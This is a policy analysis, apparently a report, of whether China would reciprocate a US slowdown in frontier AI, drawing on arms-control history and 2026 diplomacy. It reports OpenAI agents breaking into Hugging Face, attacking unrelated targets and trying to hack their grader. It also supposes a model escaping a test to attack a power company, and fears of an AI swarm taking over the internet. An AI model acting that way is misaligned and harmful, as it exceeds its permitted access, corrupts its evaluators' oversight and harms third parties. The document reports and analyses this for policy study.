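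Beijing had a reason to object to a halt in nuclear testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Should Avoid New Nuclear Tests* counted 38 Chinese tests and 942 American ones up to October 1993, and put China's arsenal at 250 to 350 warheads against about 9,000 American ones. If everyone had stopped at once, the United States would have kept a huge advantage in knowledge of how warheads work, just as equal rates of AI progress would preserve its lead in AI. This gap may also explain why Clinton never carried out his threat to resume testing. Chinese tests did little to endanger the United States, so he extended the American moratorium in 1994 and again in 1995. China therefore tested for almost three years while the United States continued to refrain.

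China had also said when it would stop testing. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* recounts that on the day of its 1993 test, China promised to help conclude a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996. It later softened its terms. The Independent reported in June 1996 that China had dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, and that it would stop testing once countries signed the treaty, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The Chinese government said it would hold one more test to make sure its weapons were safe. It began its moratorium the day after that test and signed the treaty on 24 September, the second country to do so, after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

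It is hard to say how much of this was reciprocity. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) describes the moratorium as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, but it also says that China had by then built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". Many analysts give more weight to the second point because they think the last tests let China finish smaller warheads for its next missiles. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which is sympathetic to Beijing, adds that China wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and wanted to fit in with a worldwide trend. That explanation is closer to Johnston's *Social States*, a study of China's behaviour in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, which argues that social influence can lead states to cooperate even when they gain no material power from it.

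These explanations are compatible. China would hardly have signed if the United States and Russia had still been testing, so their restraint was probably necessary. It wasn't sufficient, because China did not stop until it had most of what it wanted from testing. China also ignored its rivals' voluntary pause but responded to a treaty that would bind every nuclear power.

Outsiders could easily tell that China had stopped large nuclear explosions, but small ones are harder to detect. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly testing on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the allegation that China hid the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The CTBTO, which monitors the test ban, detected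 two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day (CTBTO, 2026). But its network can identify only nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the alleged test was equivalent to about 10 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no seismic event at the test site in the databases it searched.

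Inspectors might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine countries, including China and the United States, must ratify it before then. China helped create this obstacle by insisting during the negotiations on a rule that every country capable of testing must join before the treaty takes effect.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly support such theft. The United States gave up little, because it already said that it spied for national security and not to help its companies. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues write in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (2015) that China appeared to accept this distinction for the first time.

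Obama had put a lot of pressure on China before the agreement. American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies behind serious cyberattacks, and nine days before the agreement he said publicly that the United States was prepared to take countermeasures. The Chinese authorities reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at the US government's request before Xi arrived.

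The best evidence of what followed comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China or to serve Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to a Washington Post report that China Digital Times (2016) quoted.

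But the fall began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributes it partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure. Lawfare gives the agreement more credit, describing a rapid drop afterwards to almost nothing. That overstates the drop, since FireEye also found that 13 Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

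Some of the hacking also moved elsewhere. One group that seemed to have stopped attacking American organisations broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by the Russian company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. The Council also warns that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier. Security companies can count only the break-ins they detect, so their counts can fall even if the number of break-ins doesn't.

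By 2018 Americans disagreed about whether China was honoring the deal. Asia Times reported that the US Trade Representative had concluded China was still breaking into American companies' networks for commercial information. That office was investigating Chinese trade practices at the time, and its findings supported the case for tariffs. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS told Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think" the deal was holding, while an industry source said the theft had decreased but not stopped.

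The agreement probably reinforced a decline that had other causes. It shows that Beijing can curb a profitable activity when continuing looks likely to damage its interests. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to voluntary American restraint, because Washington relied on a threat.

### Nuclear arms talks

China has been much less willing to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal. In July 2020, when the United States wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia, Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to take part "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level. Fu risked nothing with this offer because he expected Washington to refuse it, adding, "we know that that's not going to happen" (Associated Press, 2020). The United States would have had to scrap more than 4,500 warheads, since it had at least 5,000 and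 China had about 320, according to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks until the US reduces its arsenal* (2020).

He demanded an equal ceiling, and by refusing anything less China kept its freedom to catch up. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which also supplied the 2020 figure, estimated that China had at least 600 warheads by January 2025. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Beijing was still arguing that it was too far behind to take part.

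China and the United States held direct talks on arms control on 6 November 2023, but the talks did not last. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that China's foreign ministry said on 17 July 2024 that it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. In the previous month alone, the United States had announced approval of $360 million worth of loitering munitions and $300 million worth of aircraft parts. China had also suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022. Xi and Joe Biden still agreed their statement on AI and nuclear weapons four months after the July announcement.

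China's position may have softened since then. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they agreed no limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the old condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the Chinese position accurately, Beijing now asks for less than half of what Fu demanded in 2020.

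Trump called such a cut "a hard thing to do for me". Earlier in the year he had also rejected a Russian offer of mutual restraint. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was expiring, Putin proposed that both countries keep to its main limits while they negotiated a new one. Trump's secretary of state called instead for a new agreement that included China.

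### Refrigerant gases

China's best record of matching restraint is outside security. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not damage the ozone layer, but most warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together on reducing HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In October 2016 almost every country accepted binding cuts in the Kigali Amendment to that treaty.

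The Kigali Amendment set an earlier schedule for rich countries, which started cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reduce them by 85% by 2036. China had to freeze its production and use in 2024, starts cutting in 2029 and must reach an 80% reduction by 2045. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones, including China, switch to other gases. China formally accepted the amendment in June 2021, more than a year before the US Senate approved it.

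China has not always enforced such rules well. The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, an older gas that destroys ozone, from 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and punished some illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back sharply.

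Foreign scientists detected the breach from outside China because the gas drifted across the sea. China also had little reason to defend the breach, since the companies responsible were saving money on insulating foam rather than adding to national power.

### Three cases between the United States and the Soviet Union

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He attached no conditions, though he supported a British proposal for a treaty. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to a country that had nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer countries might acquire them. At first Moscow's response looked excellent. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention,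 which did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet government then expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

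Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans were hiding their work better, but the United States had stopped and had turned part of its main laboratory over to cancer research. The lack of checks therefore let the Soviet Union cheat, and it also let Soviet officials assume they were only doing what the Americans did.

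On 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev began a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests and promised to continue it if the United States stopped testing too. The Reagan administration refused. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it could not adequately verify a ban.

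Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In the summer of 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the objection about verification, but the United States kept testing, which suggests that it cared more about its new weapons than about verification. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, a few weeks after the first American test of that year.

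Four years later the Soviet Union responded to American restraint within eight days. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He also took bombers off alert and invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, remove nuclear weapons from ships and take Soviet bombers off alert. The exchange resembled the graduated, announced steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended in the 1960s.

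Neither leader waited for a treaty or demanded inspections. The United States finished bringing its weapons home within a year. The Soviet Union and then Russia withdrew thousands more, though outsiders could not confirm how many Russia destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

Each side had its own reasons to act. Short-range weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose once eastern Europe was free. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush feared that the Soviet Union would break up and lose track of its warheads. Both governments might have withdrawn many of these weapons eventually, but without Bush's announcement the Soviet withdrawal would probably have come later and been more dangerous.

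In his speech of 5 October 1991, Gorbachev also announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, and American legislators passed their own the next year. He had made nearly the same offer in 1985 without success. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and many in Congress saw little need for new warheads.

### What separated matched from unmatched restraint

Four conditions seem to have affected the responses. In the table, the responder is the government whose restraint the other side wanted.

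| Case | Could others see whether it complied? | Responder's position | Main pressure on it | Value to it of carrying on | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, China, 1992–96 | Yes, except for very small tests | Far behind | Diplomatic protests | High until it had finished its tests | Stopped after almost four years |
| Commercial hacking, China, 2015 | Partly | Behind in technology | Threat of sanctions | Mostly economic | Reduced it, with later disputes |
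| Nuclear arms limits, China, from 2020 | Partly | Far behind | Diplomatic requests | High | Refused |
| HFCs, China, 2016 | Yes, from measurements of the air | Poorer, but a major producer | Diplomacy, with money on offer | Economic only | Accepted, on a slower schedule |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1969–72 | Hardly at all | Broadly equal overall | Little | High, in Soviet eyes | Signed a treaty and broke it |
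| Nuclear tests, United States, 1985–87 | Yes | Equal or ahead | Public opinion | High | Refused |
| Short-range weapons, Soviet Union, 1991 | Partly | In decline | Fear of losing control of warheads | Low | Matched in eight days |

Governments' responses most closely matched how much they themselves expected to gain from carrying on. They agreed fairly readily to give up things they saw as having little military use, and refused, delayed or cheated when they expected a military benefit. Nixon was right that biological weapons added little to American power, but his restraint did not persuade Soviet planners that such weapons would add little to Soviet power.

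Visibility mattered more for compliance afterwards than for whether a government agreed to restraint at the start. Washington refused to join a nuclear test moratorium in 1985 even though it was visible, and Moscow accepted nuclear weapons withdrawals in 1991 even though they were poorly monitored. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 emissions within a few years, and the emissions then fell. Soviet biologists kept their illegal weapons programme secret for almost two decades.

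China was reluctant to accept a nuclear freeze because it was behind. It kept testing until it had a force it considered adequate, and it refused arms limits that would have held it far below the United States. An agreement can allow for a country's different starting point, as the Kigali Amendment did by giving China more time to cut its use of certain refrigerants. But extra time is easier to concede for refrigerants than for weapons, because a rival that is slower to give up a refrigerant gains no power to coerce anyone.

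Pressure helped most in the hacking case, where China could avoid a specific punishment by changing a specific activity. Diplomatic protest was less effective. It may have influenced when China stopped nuclear testing, but it did not prevent any of the seven tests China conducted after the other powers had stopped.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

These seven cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because several conditions usually changed together. The selection is also biased towards famous episodes and may miss offers that rivals ignored, since those are easier to forget. The fact that some of these rivals matched restraint therefore doesn't mean that China is similarly likely to match a slowdown in AI.

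Frontier AI most resembles the harder cases. Chinese leaders expect large economic and military benefits from it. China is behind, and a freeze would keep it there. Foreigners would also have trouble telling whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. Beijing's refusal of nuclear limits is therefore a better guide to how it would respond to a cap on frontier training than its acceptance of HFC cuts. A narrower restriction, such as one on models that help people make pathogens, would have better prospects because neither government would gain much by breaking it.

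Fear of losing control of AI makes restraint in developing it more like the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, when Moscow had its own reason to pull back its scattered warheads. If Beijing came to see a particular kind of AI development as a danger to China itself, it too would have its own reason to hold back, and would need less trust in the United States to match an American step.

The speed of AI progress would make the success of the test ban hard to repeat. China stopped testing 46 months after the last American test, but the eight-month lead in the earlier example would be gone in 16 months. The United States could safely wait for China in the 1990s because it had thousands of warheads, and a few more Chinese tests did not threaten its ability to deter an attack. It has no comparable margin of safety in AI, although the follower effect might give it some extra time.

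Nuclear powers can also reach a point where they have enough weapons. China could stop testing in 1996 partly because a few hundred reliable warheads would deter an attack even if the United States had thousands. It is unclear whether any level of AI would similarly satisfy Beijing. If its leaders mainly want useful tools for factories and the armed forces, they may be satisfied well short of superintelligence. But if they come to think that each stronger model brings a further military advantage, they would have no natural stopping point.

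Private companies also complicate the comparison. Governments ran the nuclear test sites and could order them closed, but in both countries companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. The hacking case is the nearest parallel, because the hackers ranged from military units to contractors and criminals. FireEye found that some groups changed their behaviour while others carried on, and it doubted that Beijing directed them all. China has more control over Alibaba and DeepSeek than it had over freelance hackers, but an agreement on AI would depend on whether it used that control.

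## The slowdown calls of 2026 and Beijing's answers

Chinese and American officials had discussed AI on and off for more than two years before the head of a leading American company asked for a slowdown. They held their first formal talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed while Joe Biden was president, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). NOTUS reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told CNBC about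 a planned AI safety protocol covering who gets to use the technology. Such a protocol might keep AI away from terrorists, but rules about users do not limit how fast either country develops it.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic started the autumn's argument with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

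Two developments had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, where, in his account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

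His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the sort of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
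3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

China comes into the plan at the third step. "Global pacing will require cooperation with China," Amodei wrote, as quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. According to Qi, he told CBS News the next day that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

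In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to hold China back. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He wanted the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling, the distillation of American models, and China's remote use of data centres in other countries.

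Combining these requests makes some sense, since American companies would need a larger lead if they slowed down and China refused to join. But it also gives China more reason to refuse. In the earlier example, A's lead stays at 8 months if B matches its slower rate. If tighter chip controls cut B's advance from 6 months' worth to 5, the lead grows to 9 months, so B would be agreeing both to slow down and to fall further behind.

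### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats the company leaders' statements as new commitments, but executives can commit only their own companies. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

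Trump answered on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, by playing down the calls for his administration to slow AI. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also dismissed fears about AI and human survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China a competitive advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent was milder, and thought that laboratories should be accountable for what they make but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

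Asked about the essay on Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He wanted all parties to work together on the open and inclusive development of AI. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

A second official reply is less certain. Stan, citing the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry in Beijing took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. But the Associated Press describes the ministry as answering the FBI and two other American agencies, which, a few days before the essay came out, had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless, said that many AI companies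 use distillation, and charged the United States with seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The two remarks are so alike that the first may also have been about distillation. It is safer to treat Guo's words as the Chinese government's only clear reply to the essay.

The Global Times was much harsher than Guo. Its editorial on Sunday described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and as a Cold War playbook for AI. Its report on Monday quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that decides national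 security. Liu's argument may help explain why a foreign ministry replied to a chief executive's essay.

In an article two days later, Qi went further and put Amodei in the same camp as Mike Johnson, the Speaker who had ruled out a moratorium. In Qi's view, Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma's prediction is a little too sweeping, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training for a time after their accidents that summer. But those pauses were not part of any agreement on pacing, and Anthropic's step in September opened the company to inspection without slowing it down.

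Trump thought a slowdown would help China, and the Global Times thought it would help the United States. Either could be right, depending on the terms. China would gain if only American companies slowed, while the United States would gain if both countries slowed equally and Washington tightened chip controls. Amodei's essay left the terms of any agreement with China open, so each government could assume the terms it feared most.

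The Chinese complaint about chips is the most substantial of these objections, and some analysts in the United States share it. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would see an obvious question: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to the most advanced computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's essay gives China a reason to cooperate, since runaway AI would threaten China too. But that reason depends on how much Beijing fears runaway AI, and Chinese officials had given little sign that they feared it enough to accept permanent second place.

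### The state visit of September

China criticized the essay harshly but still talked to the American government. On 24 September, ten days after Guo's remark, the commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) and China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) both report that it took place during the eighth round of the countries' economic and trade consultations. The announcement left out the Geneva talks, perhaps because "first" meant first within the trade consultations.

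In this setting, officials who negotiate tariffs and export licences can also bargain over chips, which diplomats meeting only about safety could not easily do. But a trade dispute could now end the AI talks too.

During his visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and together guard against its misuse. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. Neither man proposed any limits, though Xi's tone suggested that he was more willing to accept them.

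The White House published its account of the visit on the Friday evening, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's followed on Saturday. AI was one of eight outcomes in the Chinese list, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), alongside tariff cuts, drug enforcement and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The two governments' accounts of the AI agreement are almost identical:

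| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Contact after accidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
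| Limits on development | None | None |

The difference in names is smaller than it looks. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun to say "super intelligence" instead, so in American documents the new term covers ordinary AI too. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept to "AI". The American version alone might suggest that Beijing had agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability, but nothing in the Chinese version indicates this.

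The incident channel could be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, if the Americans had noticed the escape and were willing to admit it. But both countries could run the channel perfectly and still develop AI as fast as they can. CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit, though they valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from getting worse.

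On 28 September China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Two weeks earlier it had spoken of "fearmongering". The change probably reflects who was speaking to China more than any new view of pacing. Beijing had rebuffed an essay by a company that wanted to cut off China's chip supply, then welcomed an agreement with a president who asked for no limits.

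### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This seems to be the voluntary agreement that some coverage called the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during and after training. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

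The outside auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, so the accord took up part of his first step. It also took up part of the second, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set common safety standards. But it left out his limits on the rate of progress, and the four layers include no others. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

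If Beijing had wanted to match American restraint that autumn, it would have found very little in the accord to match. China could have asked Alibaba and DeepSeek to adopt the same four layers, which might have made their models safer. Both countries would then have had better audits, but the race between them would have continued unchanged.

### November

Bessent said on 11 November that the two countries had launched their new dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Its start had already been announced at least twice, by the commerce ministry on 24 September and in the summit documents two days later. But some of the content was new. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the alert channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's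 models, and that the governments also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models.

The exchange on testing is the part of the plan most relevant to restraint. Two countries that wanted to cap dangerous abilities would first need to agree on how to measure them. If their testers learned to trust each other's methods, a later agreement would be easier to write. But governments can share testing methods just because each wants better ones, so the plan is weak evidence that either would accept a cap.

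Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival. They discussed "guardrails" for AI and the need to keep it under human control. These words commit a government to very little, since almost every developer already says its systems have guardrails and are under human control. New chip limits just before the meeting made Lee's question about cooperation harder to answer. Trump also rejected global rules for AI. That position left room for a bargain with China alone, but he did not propose one.

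Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also came out in November and dealt mostly with American law. He outlined legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps in the same direction. He also praised the White House for setting up the incident channel with China.

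In his September outline, the third step of his plan was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking verification seriously. In November he wrote that in this step the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He had wanted both all along, but now chip controls were part of the step that was supposed to win China's cooperation. Chinese officials probably did not find this version more attractive.

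The domestic part of the essay may matter more to China in the end. A law limiting how fast American companies could automate their own research would be real restraint by the United States that did not depend on a chief executive's promise. China could then match that restraint or ignore it. For now, the speed limits are one company's proposal, which Congress has not passed.

Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". But early in December he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against delays by the United States alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). This is closer to an offer than anything in the essays, because it makes restraint by one side depend on restraint by the other. It may not appeal to Beijing, because freezing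 each country at its current level would preserve the American lead.

### Whether anyone made China an offer

An offer would test China's willingness to reciprocate if it stated what each side must do, made American restraint conditional on Chinese restraint, came from someone who could bind the United States, and let Beijing accept, amend or refuse it. No public proposal in 2026 met all four conditions.

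| Proposal | Whom it could bind | What it asked of China | What it gave China | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic, on evaluators | To coordinate on pacing eventually, with less access to chips | Slower American progress, if others agreed | Foreign ministry criticised it and state media called it containment |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments, politically | Talks and warnings of accidents | The same | Accepted |
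| White House Accord, September | Six American companies, morally | Nothing | Nothing | None needed |
| Exchange of testing practices, November | Both governments, politically | To share methods | The same | Accepted in principle |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic, on its own voluntary steps | To coordinate on safety, with chip controls kept | Slower American progress, if Congress agreed | None known |
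| Amodei's condition for a pause, December | Nobody | A verifiable freeze | An American freeze | None known |

The proposals for restraint came from Amodei, who could not speak for the US government, and the government's own proposals did not ask for restraint. Amodei could promise that Anthropic would admit evaluators, but he could not promise that Google would delay a training run, and he had no power to change export controls. Trump had already dismissed Amodei's first essay by the time Guo replied to it. Even if Guo had announced that Monday that China accepted, the two countries would have had no agreement, because Trump did not want one.

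One could object that this standard is too strict, because governments often sound each other out through private citizens, and a foreign ministry that wanted a deal could have treated the essay as an opening. The Soviet leadership used American scientists this way in 1986, when it let them set up instruments near its test site. China could have invited Amodei to Beijing or publicly asked what terms Washington had in mind. As far as outsiders know, it did neither. But an opening from a private citizen works best when his government is at least curious about the answer, and Trump's comments suggested that Washington was not.

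China refused no specific proposal in 2026. It criticised an essay and accepted the proposals that governments made, all of which required little of it. The plainest refusals came from Americans. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, and Trump rejected global rules. This does not show that China was more willing to cooperate. A government can easily sound open to cooperation when it knows the other side will refuse, as Fu Cong did when he promised to join nuclear talks on a condition he expected Washington to reject.

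### Reading Beijing's replies

The replies do at least show that the Chinese government is willing to discuss AI accidents and testing with the United States at an official level, even within days of a public row about chips and distillation. Those who expected Beijing to treat the whole subject as an American trick were wrong. China has also accepted reciprocal obligations on AI, although the obligation to warn of accidents is much less demanding than one to slow down.

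Beijing's answers also show that if a serious offer came, China would probably soon bring chips into any discussion of the pace of AI. Guo complained of confrontation, the Global Times of containment, and the commerce ministry of monopoly, and all three complaints stem from American control over technology that China wants. Raising chips could be a sincere objection to unfair terms or a convenient way to get them, and the public statements fit both.

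Beijing did not announce that China would slow down as soon as the United States did, an omission more interesting than most of what it said. The offer would have carried almost no risk, because Trump would almost certainly have declined, and it would have embarrassed Washington and made China look like the responsible power. Perhaps Chinese officials feared that someone might accept. Or they may not yet have had a position on pacing, or may have thought that any praise for the essay would help the case for chip controls. The first explanation counts against reciprocity, and the other two are barely relevant to it.

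The analyst in the earlier example, who put the chance that China would reciprocate at 20%, could treat this silence as weak evidence against it. Suppose she thinks a China that would reciprocate had a 0.8 chance of making no such announcement, and one that would not had a 0.95 chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, and her estimate falls to 17%. China's agreement to the incident channel is evidence for reciprocation. If she thinks a China that would reciprocate had a 0.95 chance of agreeing, and one that would not had a 0.85 chance, the agreement alone would raise her estimate from 20% to 22%. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would change her estimate much more in either direction.

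The published record may also leave out the most important exchanges. Officials met on AI in September and planned to meet again in November, and either side could have brought up limits on training in private, where a refusal would embarrass nobody. Neither government has reported doing so. If an American official proposed such limits with the president's backing, we would learn more from Beijing's answer than from all of the public statements.

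## What China would want in return and how compliance could be checked

Whether China would match American restraint depends on what Washington asked for and what it offered. Beijing might refuse an equal slowdown on its own but accept it in exchange for access to advanced chips. It might also sign a cap on training compute that nobody could check, but refuse the same cap if it required foreign inspectors.

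### The least China would accept

A country has reason to accept a deal only if it expects to do better with the deal than without it. What it expects without a deal is called its reservation value. For a country that is behind, this includes the hope of catching up, which a deal that froze the gap would take away.

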